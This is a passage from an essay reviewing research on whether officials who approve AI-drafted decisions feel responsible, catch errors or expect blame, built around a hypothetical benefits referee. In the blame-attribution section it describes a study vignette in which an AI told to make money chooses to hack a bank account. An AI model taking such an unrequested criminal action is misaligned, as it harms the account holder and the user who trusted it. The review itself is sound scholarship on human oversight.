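
The experiments on orders involved human superiors. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) is closer to AI preparation. In it, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. Each cadet saw a radar grid showing groups of allies and sometimes an enemy. Five allies would die if the cadet left the enemy alone. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the morally hard trials it also risked killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby.

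The cadets worked with three levels of help. At the lowest, they had only a visual aid for judging distances. At the next, the system also showed how risky an attack would be, and at the highest it recommended whether to attack. Afterwards they rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 (not responsible at all) to 100 (entirely responsible). The average was 84 with the visual aid, 72 with the risk display and 59 with the recommendation. Ratings with the risk display and with the recommendation were both significantly lower than with the visual aid alone, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Binding did not change with the level of help.

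Even with a recommendation, the cadets felt much more responsible than not. Although their stated responsibility dropped, they attacked about as often at every level. Outsiders may judge responsibility similarly. In Liu and Li's *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), observers held a human reviewer less responsible when an AI had prepared more of a legal decision.

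As in Hollis's case, a machine proposed what to do and the cadets decided. But the cadets could see the whole situation on the screen and work out the answer themselves, and refusing the advice was as easy as taking it. Hollis has to open page 31 to find out that the draft is wrong, and rejecting it takes longer than signing it. She also receives a finished order with reasons, which may make the decision feel less like hers than a simple "yes" or "no" on a screen would.

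*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes another experiment with cadets as drone operators, which compared working without AI to working with an aggressive or a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally hard trials, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Binding was stronger in the morally hard trials than in the easier ones.

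The cadets' responsibility ratings fell when an AI took part, whereas their time estimates changed with how hard the moral choice was. Because these results come from different comparisons, they don't show that the cadets experienced the hard decisions as their own while denying responsibility for them. The cadets could have felt more involved in hard decisions and also thought that an adviser shared the responsibility.

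### Doubts about binding

The two drone experiments also gave conflicting results. Binding was weaker in the morally hard trials in the 2023 pilot but stronger in the 2025 experiment. The researchers had expected it to be stronger both times, because earlier work had found that moral situations increase the sense of agency. If similar tasks with similar cadets can give opposite results, a single result from this measure shouldn't carry much weight.

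Binding also depends on the length of the delay. In the autopilot experiment, automation significantly affected time estimates when the feedback came after 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, but not after 750. Yet the experiments with orders found effects at delays of 800 milliseconds or less. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding happens within a window of time that varies from task to task. If so, an experiment that finds no difference is hard to interpret, because the experimenters might have chosen the wrong delays.

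The method stops working at longer delays. The first 2022 study did not measure binding because the shocks came between 2.5 and 6 seconds after the button press, and earlier research had found that changes in agency no longer affect time estimates when the outcome comes more than four seconds after the action. Pruitt's benefit stops at the end of the month, so an experimenter could measure Hollis's binding to a message saying "order signed" but not to Pruitt's loss of the benefit.

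Another problem is that binding seems to measure a general feeling of being in control, which a person can have about something trivial. In the 2016 experiments, orders lengthened the time estimates by a similar amount whether or not the agent harmed anyone on that trial. Hollis could feel fully in control of her signature without having thought about Pruitt.

Other indirect measures don't settle the question. In the study of military training, Caspar and colleagues also recorded the brain's response to the tone, which tends to be smaller when people act on orders. Under orders, junior cadets showed a smaller brain response but no change in binding, while senior cadets showed a change in binding but not in the brain response. The two measures may reflect different processes, and it isn't obvious which, if either, matters for responsibility.

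Ratings have their own weaknesses. Participants want to look good, and because most of these experiments had them experience and rate every condition, they could probably guess which differences interested the researchers. But they were at least asked about responsibility, and their ratings have fallen fairly consistently when someone or something else made the choice. Ratings are probably the better evidence for predicting what Hollis feels about an order.

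### Is "approve or reject" a real choice?

*Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by putting each of its 274 participants in only one condition. Participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the condition. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

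Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one action also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Ratings of the system developer's responsibility did not differ between the conditions, so participants did not simply shift their share to the developer.

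This is worrying for Hollis, because participants with only one available action could still reject it. Formally, they had the same choice she has, to approve or refuse what the machine proposes. Removing five of the six actions made participants feel less responsible, but removing four did not, which suggests that people experience accepting or rejecting one action differently from choosing between two.

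However, rejecting the drone's only available action left the drone in trouble. *Don't blame me* calls an option that can't resolve the situation a "pseudo-choice". Participants in that condition rejected the action in just 22 of 700 decisions, though the other conditions had only 6 to 11 rejections each. (These counts add up to 50, but the paper gives a total of 44 elsewhere.) The AI was also right in the first nine rounds, so participants had little reason to reject its proposal.

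Hollis's power to reject is more than that, because a refusal protects Pruitt, as long as her workload lets her use it. But a Nevada referee who rejects a draft has to produce another, because the person who appealed is waiting for a ruling. A referee with enough time can write whatever ruling the evidence supports, which is a wider choice than any participant had, though a referee without that time is closer to the person watching the drone.

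Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's sense of agency was weakest with one option, stronger with a medium number, and strongest with the most. In the drone experiment, ratings of responsibility were also lowest with one option, but they did not increase beyond two. The results may differ because a sense of control can grow with every extra option, while people may feel responsible as soon as they could have done something else.

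An agency could have the system write two orders for Pruitt, one ending his benefit and one continuing it, and ask Hollis to choose. The drone experiment suggests that this might make her feel more responsible than approving a single draft would. It could also make her look for evidence that favors one order over the other. But she would have to be realistically able to sign the order continuing the benefit. If the system always wrote that order badly, or if her manager questioned her whenever she chose it, Hollis might feel fully responsible for an outcome she could hardly change, and she would be easier to blame without Pruitt being any better protected.

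Researchers could find out whether the problem is the yes-or-no format or the lack of a workable "no" by repeating the drone experiment with one available action and a reject option that landed the drone safely. If participants then felt as responsible as those with two actions, an agency could keep its single draft and concentrate on making it easy for Hollis to refuse.

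## Do approvers notice what is wrong?

Making refusal easy doesn't help if Hollis never notices that Pruitt's order is wrong. She could feel fully responsible for everything she signs and still miss what is on page 31. Most of the evidence on how often people catch a machine's mistakes comes from research on automation bias, which began with studies of pilots.

### Two ways to miss an unlawful clause

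A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong advice despite better evidence, and an error of omission by failing to deal with a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Hollis would make an error of commission if she signed Pruitt's order, because the draft puts his income over the limit and the bank record shows that it wasn't.

A reviewer can make both errors on the same legal memo. Suppose the director asks whether the agency can recover overpayments by reducing people's benefits before it hears their appeals. An AI system drafts a six-page memo, and an agency lawyer has to sign it. One clause says that the agency may start deductions on the day it sends a notice, but the regulation it cites requires the agency to wait 30 days. The lawyer makes an error of commission if she accepts the clause without opening the regulation, or if she reads the regulation and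 decides that the memo must be relying on some exception. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the memo leaves out a statute forbidding any deduction from disability benefits.

The missing statute is harder to catch. The lawyer can check the 30-day rule by looking up the memo's citation, but nothing in the memo leads to the statute. She would have to know about it already or research the question from scratch, which the memo was supposed to spare her.

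The memo reads as if a careful colleague wrote it, whereas clumsy writing might have made the approver suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

### Errors in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students with only the gauges. When the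 aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

These students had the correct information on the screen and a reason to look at it, yet the aid still made them worse at noticing. However, they were doing several tasks at once and had little at stake. Hollis can take her files one at a time, but she has to search a long file for the one page that serves as her gauge.

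The same psychologists then tested accountability as a remedy. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), they told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect they had to justify. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but those accountable for responding quickly or keeping the aircraft on course did not.

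Telling Hollis that she is accountable probably isn't enough. If her manager only asks how many files she has cleared, she is accountable for speed, and holding the students accountable for speed didn't improve their accuracy. If her manager instead rechecked five of her files each week and asked how she had verified the income in each, that would be closer to the kind of accountability that worked.

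Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already have so much formal accountability that an experimenter can't add much. The same may be true of Nevada's referees, whose agency says they have full accountability for their rulings. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case making others feel accountable might not make them check more.

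The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that evidence of automation bias has accumulated for generative AI, and that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. The report lists greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation. For AI systems, it mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on the system.

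### What public officials do with advice

Studies of government decisions are less alarming. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. In the first experiment, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

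The second experiment had the same result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

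They tested for automation bias by checking whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. Someone who trusts both equally, but too much, would show no bias on this test. If Hollis would have signed the same order just as readily from a colleague's draft, the AI system has not made her less attentive, but Pruitt still loses his benefit.

Dutch police officers also seem to follow advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment published in 2023, officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

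This could protect people from a machine's mistakes, since officers who already have a view can reject advice that contradicts it. But it is a poor safeguard when the official is inclined to agree with a wrongful action. If Hollis suspects that many claimants hide income, the draft about Pruitt matches what she expected. An unlawful order against an unpopular group might get the least scrutiny from the officials who most dislike that group, whether or not a machine wrote it.

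Unlike the police officers, Hollis forms no opinion about Pruitt before she reads the draft. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of people writing with a chatbot's help, in which its suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions. If the draft shapes Hollis's view of the case, she can't use that view as an independent check on the draft.

### When the faulty advice comes from a language model

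The best recent experiments with professionals are about medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

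Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. They named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Those averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases had sound ones. If that group matched the first group's 90.5% on the sound cases, it must have got about 62% right on the flawed ones to average roughly 76%. So physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, but missed it in almost four flawed cases out of ten. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it can't show how many of these they would have missed anyway.

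*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. The paper also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that the lawyer with the memo would defer more on whether anything is missing than on whether a citation is right, because omissions are much harder to check.

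A study by Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect, although it did not use a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

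| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Using AI may also weaken the skills that come with experience. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after three months with AI support. Hollis may once have worked out claimants' incomes herself, but an official who has only ever approved drafts might not recognise a back payment even with the bank record open.

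Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who had the model could have improved their scores by trusting it more.

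It may therefore be reasonable for Hollis to rely on a good tool for ordinary files. But the tool's record on ordinary files is weak evidence about an order that someone has designed to be wrong. If the director arranged for the tool to count unlabelled deposits as income, its accuracy on everything else would only make the policy harder to notice.

Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI less in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help and did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the conclusions physicians would have reached anyway.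 The result also doesn't show what physicians would do with a wrong assessment.

The UK Home Office has tried language models on work closer to Hollis's. In 2024 it ran two small pilots with asylum caseworkers, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service. One tool summarised interview transcripts and saved an average of 23 minutes per case. The other searched and summarised policy on applicants' home countries and saved 37 minutes. The Home Office reviewed the outcomes and said neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. This is reassuring about typical cases, but a small pilot might not contain an error of omission, such as a summary that leaves out one crucial sentence about torture.

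Errors in government files will usually be rarer than in these experiments, where 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong. If one draft in ten is wrong, Hollis sees four bad orders a day and has good reason to keep checking. If the tool improves until one in a thousand is wrong, she sees one about every five weeks. Far fewer people would lose their benefits by mistake, but she would probably be less likely to catch any particular error.

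### Is it easier to accept than to reject?

The design of the approval screen can also affect whether officials look for errors. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants' cases to its staff for action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's manuals after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that these rules push busy officials towards accepting.

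The rule that Hollis must explain each rejection probably discourages her from rejecting files. If each explanation took four minutes, it would use a third of the time she has for a file. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also less likely if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

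The effect of the different time limits is less clear. Officials might reject more freely if they know they can change their minds, but a longer period also gives a manager more time to talk them out of rejecting.

Asking officials why they reject recommendations could help developers find faults. An agency could get the same information without favouring acceptance by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject. Before signing Pruitt's order, Hollis might have to enter the source of the March income and the page that proves it, which she couldn't do honestly without finding page 31. Letting her enter "reviewed and agreed" would achieve much less, because she could paste the same words into every file.

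The Home Office disputes that the tool makes decisions. Its reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's information rights regulator. The Home Office said that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should look at next, and that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. It sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in a separate casework system. This step could give an official a second chance to notice a mistake, though she might treat it as data entry.

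The Commissioner accepted this explanation. However, the dispute was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and the Commissioner did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. Privacy International reads the training materials differently, and says they mention recommendations on bail conditions and deportations. In August 2025 it made a formal complaint to the same regulator, alleging that migrants appeared to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tools.

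### What an override rate can show

Critics of a system like IPIC might point to a low override rate, meaning the share of recommendations that officials reject, as proof that they are rubber-stamping. But officials should rarely reject recommendations that are rarely wrong. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong drafts that officials reject, and *f* the share of correct drafts that they reject, then the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Three imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 drafts show how little this number reveals:

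| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Override rate | Wrong orders signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful staff, good tool | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Careless staff, poor tool | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Staff who reject every tenth draft, poor tool | 200 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 180 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, although one signs no wrong orders and the other signs 180. The third office overrides the tool five times as often as the second but protects people no better. Real experts may behave a little like the third office. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

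An agency has to know which drafts were wrong to judge its reviewers. It could have someone with plenty of time redo a random sample of files, including ones that officials approved. It could also plant errors in a few drafts, as in a reliance drill, and withdraw them before they affected anyone. The Home Office said in its first response to the person who had requested the IPIC documents that it checks the tool's data and rules every year using random samples. Those checks could help to estimate *e*, but an agency also needs *d* to know whether its staff catch mistakes.

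An override rate can still be a useful warning when there is other evidence. If an audit finds that 10% of drafts are wrong and officials reject 1%, they must be signing at least nine wrong drafts for every hundred they review. Very short review times would also be suspicious, such as the seconds that some military officers reportedly spent on each target. A sudden fall in overrides after a manager starts publishing each official's clearance rate would also justify a closer look.

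### Missing the error or signing anyway

An agency could know that Hollis signed a wrong order without knowing why. She may never have opened page 31. She may have opened it, seen the back payment and assumed that the system had applied a part of the regulation she didn't know. Or she may have known that the order was wrong and signed it because she thought the decision belonged to someone else. She would need more time in the first case, and better knowledge of the rules or of the tool's weaknesses in the second. The third case is the only one in which she noticed the error but didn't feel responsible for it.

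Experiments on automation bias mostly concern the first two cases. The 2000 study traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to a combination of overlooking information and believing that the automated aid had better judgement. A student who trusted the aid over the gauges was mistaken about the facts and did not knowingly go along with something wrong.

Yet how responsible people feel can affect what they notice. The pilots who felt accountable checked more, and the cadets in Salatino's drone experiment reported feeling less responsible when a system advised them. If advice has the same effect on Hollis, she may stop opening bank records because she feels less responsible for getting the income figure right. That would be part of the reason she missed the back payment, but an auditor would see only an oversight. She might even avoid page 31 because she suspects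 that reading it would oblige her to write a new order, and by Thompson's standard such ignorance would not excuse her.

Researchers could study this by giving officials files with planted errors and recording which pages they opened. They could ask each official before she decided how responsible she felt for the result, and ask her privately afterwards whether she thought the order was lawful. To test whether responsibility causes checking, they would also have to vary it, for example by having half of the officials write the reasons for the order themselves. But those officials might open more pages only because they needed the information to write the reasons. A fairer comparison would have the other half read the same pages and then approve a finished draft.

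## Do approvers expect to be blamed?

Whether Hollis opens page 31 may depend partly on what she thinks would happen to her if the order turned out to be wrong. Her expectations can differ from how much others would actually blame her and how much she would blame herself. She could forgive herself for missing a back payment in a busy week and still face a disciplinary hearing. Of these, only her expectations can affect whether she signs, though she may expect guilt as well as punishment. In most experiments, researchers tell people about a mistake that has already happened and ask who is to blame for it, which doesn't measure what an approver expects before signing.

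### Splitting the blame with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had processed loan applications and that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake. Some read that the team was a person and an AI system, and others that it was two people. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, with 50 meaning an even split. Some imagined being on the team, while others judged it from outside.

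| Participant's role | The team's mistake | Person's share with a human colleague | Person's share with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team member | Discrimination (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Observer | Falsified client finances | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| Observer | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Team member | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Observer | Discrimination (fourth study) | 55.1 | 64.1 |
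| Team member | Discrimination (fourth study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI, even when they were that human member themselves. (The paper reports one figure as both 65.6 and 64.6.) This is surprising if people mainly want to avoid blame, since they could easily have blamed the AI. But in the first study, participants still gave themselves slightly less than half.

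A larger share also doesn't mean that anyone felt more responsible. Suppose Hollis would rate her own responsibility for a mistake at 60 out of 100 whoever she worked with, but would rate a colleague at 60 and an AI at 40. Her share would be 50% with the colleague and 60% with the AI, even though she felt equally responsible in both cases. This could explain why the cadets in Salatino's drone experiment, who rated only themselves, reported less responsibility when a system advised them. Their ratings also compared more help with less help, not a machine with a colleague.

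Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less free to choose. In their second study, the human's share rose by 12 points on average, and the freedom participants saw in each team member accounted for about 5 of those points. In another study, how much of a mind participants saw in the AI made no significant difference. People also disagreed more in the first study when an AI was involved (the standard deviation of the ratings was 33 points, compared with 24 with a colleague), so Hollis would find it harder to guess how any one manager or journalist would judge her.

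The studies have important limits. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, and the participants only imagined making a mistake. The slider also let participants assign responsibility to only two parties. Given more options, Hollis might assign most of it to the director who gave her forty files a day.

In a much smaller experiment, described in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people actually guide simulated aircraft past a danger zone, with sometimes incorrect advice from an AI teammate. After each of 24 short missions, participants divided the blame for anything that had gone badly. They all held the rank of two stars, and the teammate had one, two or three. Participants accepted more of the blame when the teammate looked human and ranked below them. If the same is true in an office, Hollis might blame herself more for errors by a tool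 the agency calls an assistant than for errors by one it presents as an authority on benefits law.

### When the machine takes some of the blame

Other experiments find that an AI can draw blame away from people. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), participants held live text conversations with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and controlled whether the two reached agreement. Some used an ordinary messaging app and others used one that suggested AI-written replies. When the conversation failed, people using the AI app held their partner less responsible. The title borrows Elish's term but reverses the roles, because here the AI takes blame that would otherwise fall on a person. However, the participants were judging someone else, so the result suggests that Pruitt might be less angry with Hollis if he knew an AI had written the order, but not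 that Hollis would be easier on herself.

An AI can take some of the blame even when people think of it as only a tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible on a 200-point scale if the system had been active than if it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active AI. When the warning helped avoid a crash, people rated driver and AI about equally responsible, so the AI got a larger share of the credit than of the blame. Similarly, an AI tool might get much of the credit for an approver's correct orders while she keeps most of the blame for the wrong ones.

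Longin and colleagues found no significant effect for a warning system without AI, and concluded that the AI label matters. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the driver's rating fell by 17 points in the study without AI too, and that study had only 194 participants, compared with 388 in the crash scenarios with AI.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, give the clearest account of when blame shifts between a human and an AI. Every story in their study ended with money disappearing from someone's hacked bank account. The stories varied in whether the human or the AI gave the instruction, and in how much the instruction left open. Participants rated the human and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both.

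| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 45 | 78 |
| Human told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 25 |
| AI told the human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. The exception is the last row, where the AI chose the crime but the human who carried it out got far more of the blame. This row is also the most like an AI-prepared action, since the AI had specified everything and the person only had to carry it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse an instruction in a way that an AI can't. People would probably expect the same of Hollis. But anyone told to hack a bank knows it is a crime, whereas Pruitt's order looks lawful until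 Hollis opens the bank record, so observers might blame Hollis less.

In further versions, Carro and Lagnado gave the AI's developer a part in the story, or split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that did it. Both changes reduced the blame for the human user, even though participants could have blamed everyone fully. When the user had only asked for money, splitting the AI cut the user's blame from 50 to 28. It made little difference when the user had asked for the hacking. This is some evidence that outsiders blame a person less when they hear about more contributors, at least if that person meant no harm. Newspaper readers might therefore blame Hollis less if the story mentioned the vendor, the lawyer and the payments office than if it described only "the system" and the official who signed.

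### Does following the advice protect an official?

Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow algorithms because agreeing with one is easier to defend than overruling it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this on representative samples of Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of jail. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

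Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the first experiment, with about 2,800 respondents, blame was higher by 9% of the scale when the judge had followed the algorithm than when the judge had decided alone. It was higher by 6% when the judge had overruled an algorithm that recommended jail. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce how much they blamed the judge. A second experiment with 1,423 people found no significant differences. It seems safest to conclude that the advice made little difference either way.

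One possible reason is that people expect judges to think for themselves. In the second experiment, respondents who felt the judge should have relied more on personal judgement also blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm. One of them commented, "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of their analysis is not very robust. Trust in experts also mattered when the judge had overruled the algorithm, with those who trusted experts most blaming the judge about a third more than those who trusted them least.

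In every version of the story, the judge was too lenient. Ozer and colleagues could not test the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have done no harm, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Pruitt's order was also too harsh, but the file proves the mistake.

Doctors seem to get some protection from liability when they accept an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician as jurors would. The physician had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care, and the patient was harmed. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care gave no similar protection.

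The medical case may differ from the judge's because jurors can compare a medical decision with a recognised standard, whereas giving a drunk driver probation is a matter of discretion. If so, an AI's agreement helps a professional who was already following normal practice. It might not help Hollis much, because her agency normally leaves back payments out of someone's income and the draft does not.

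Blame can also depend on how someone used the AI. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and a drug then made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Michael Bruno, a Penn State radiologist who worked on the study, says in the university's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the risk of liability could hold back investment in AI and the quality of care. An agency could likewise have Hollis look through the file once before she sees the draft, which might help her find page 31. But if jurors reward the procedure whether or not it works, she would also be safer from blame after a quick look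 that found nothing.

### Cover in Kentucky

Cover is the protection from blame that people get, or think they will get, by pointing to advice they followed. The best field evidence for it comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a court officer added up points for things like missed court dates and earlier convictions. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

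In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but it didn't change how officers calculated risk scores. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Because many judges already knew the risk levels, Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it.

Albright's model of the judge's decision resembles the earlier formula for Hollis. Let *m* be the probability that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and *M* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *d* be the probability that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* the harm to the judge from jailing someone. The judge requires money bail when *mM* > *dD*. If recommendations only provide information, this one should not have changed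 judges' decisions, because it added no information about *m* beyond the risk level. If it protects judges from blame, it lowers *M*, and judges will release some defendants without money bail whom they would otherwise have required to pay.

Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, the rate was about 15 percentage points higher than the trend among high-risk defendants would predict. Some of that increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, since the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk line, the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30–40% more likely.

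The least risky defendants, who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points, provide another check. The label "low risk" could hardly have surprised a judge, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This shows that the recommendation changed decisions, but protection from blame is only one possible explanation. Albright didn't measure what judges expected to happen to them. Judges may have taken the law as a statement of what good judges should do, or disliked having to give a reason. Albright credits "reputational cover" in the abstract of the 2024 version, but refers more cautiously to "changing the cost of certain decisions" in a later abstract. Some anecdotes support the blame explanation. Judges in New York routinely said that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released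 on low bail killed someone, critics wanted to remove the district attorney, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The effect also had limits. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Kentucky's tool was a checklist, with a recommendation that elected legislators had written into law. Hollis can't point to a legislature, so she may get less protection from blame by relying on a vendor's software, unless her agency has told her in writing to rely on it.

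Judges seeking re-election have more reason to fear blame as the vote approaches. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rearrests and missed court dates hardly changed. The judges' sense of responsibility for defendants presumably didn't change with the election, so the likely cause is the blame they expected. They might have become harsher without an algorithm too, but following its advice at least gave them a reason they could repeat in public.

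### Why imagined blame may not predict a signature

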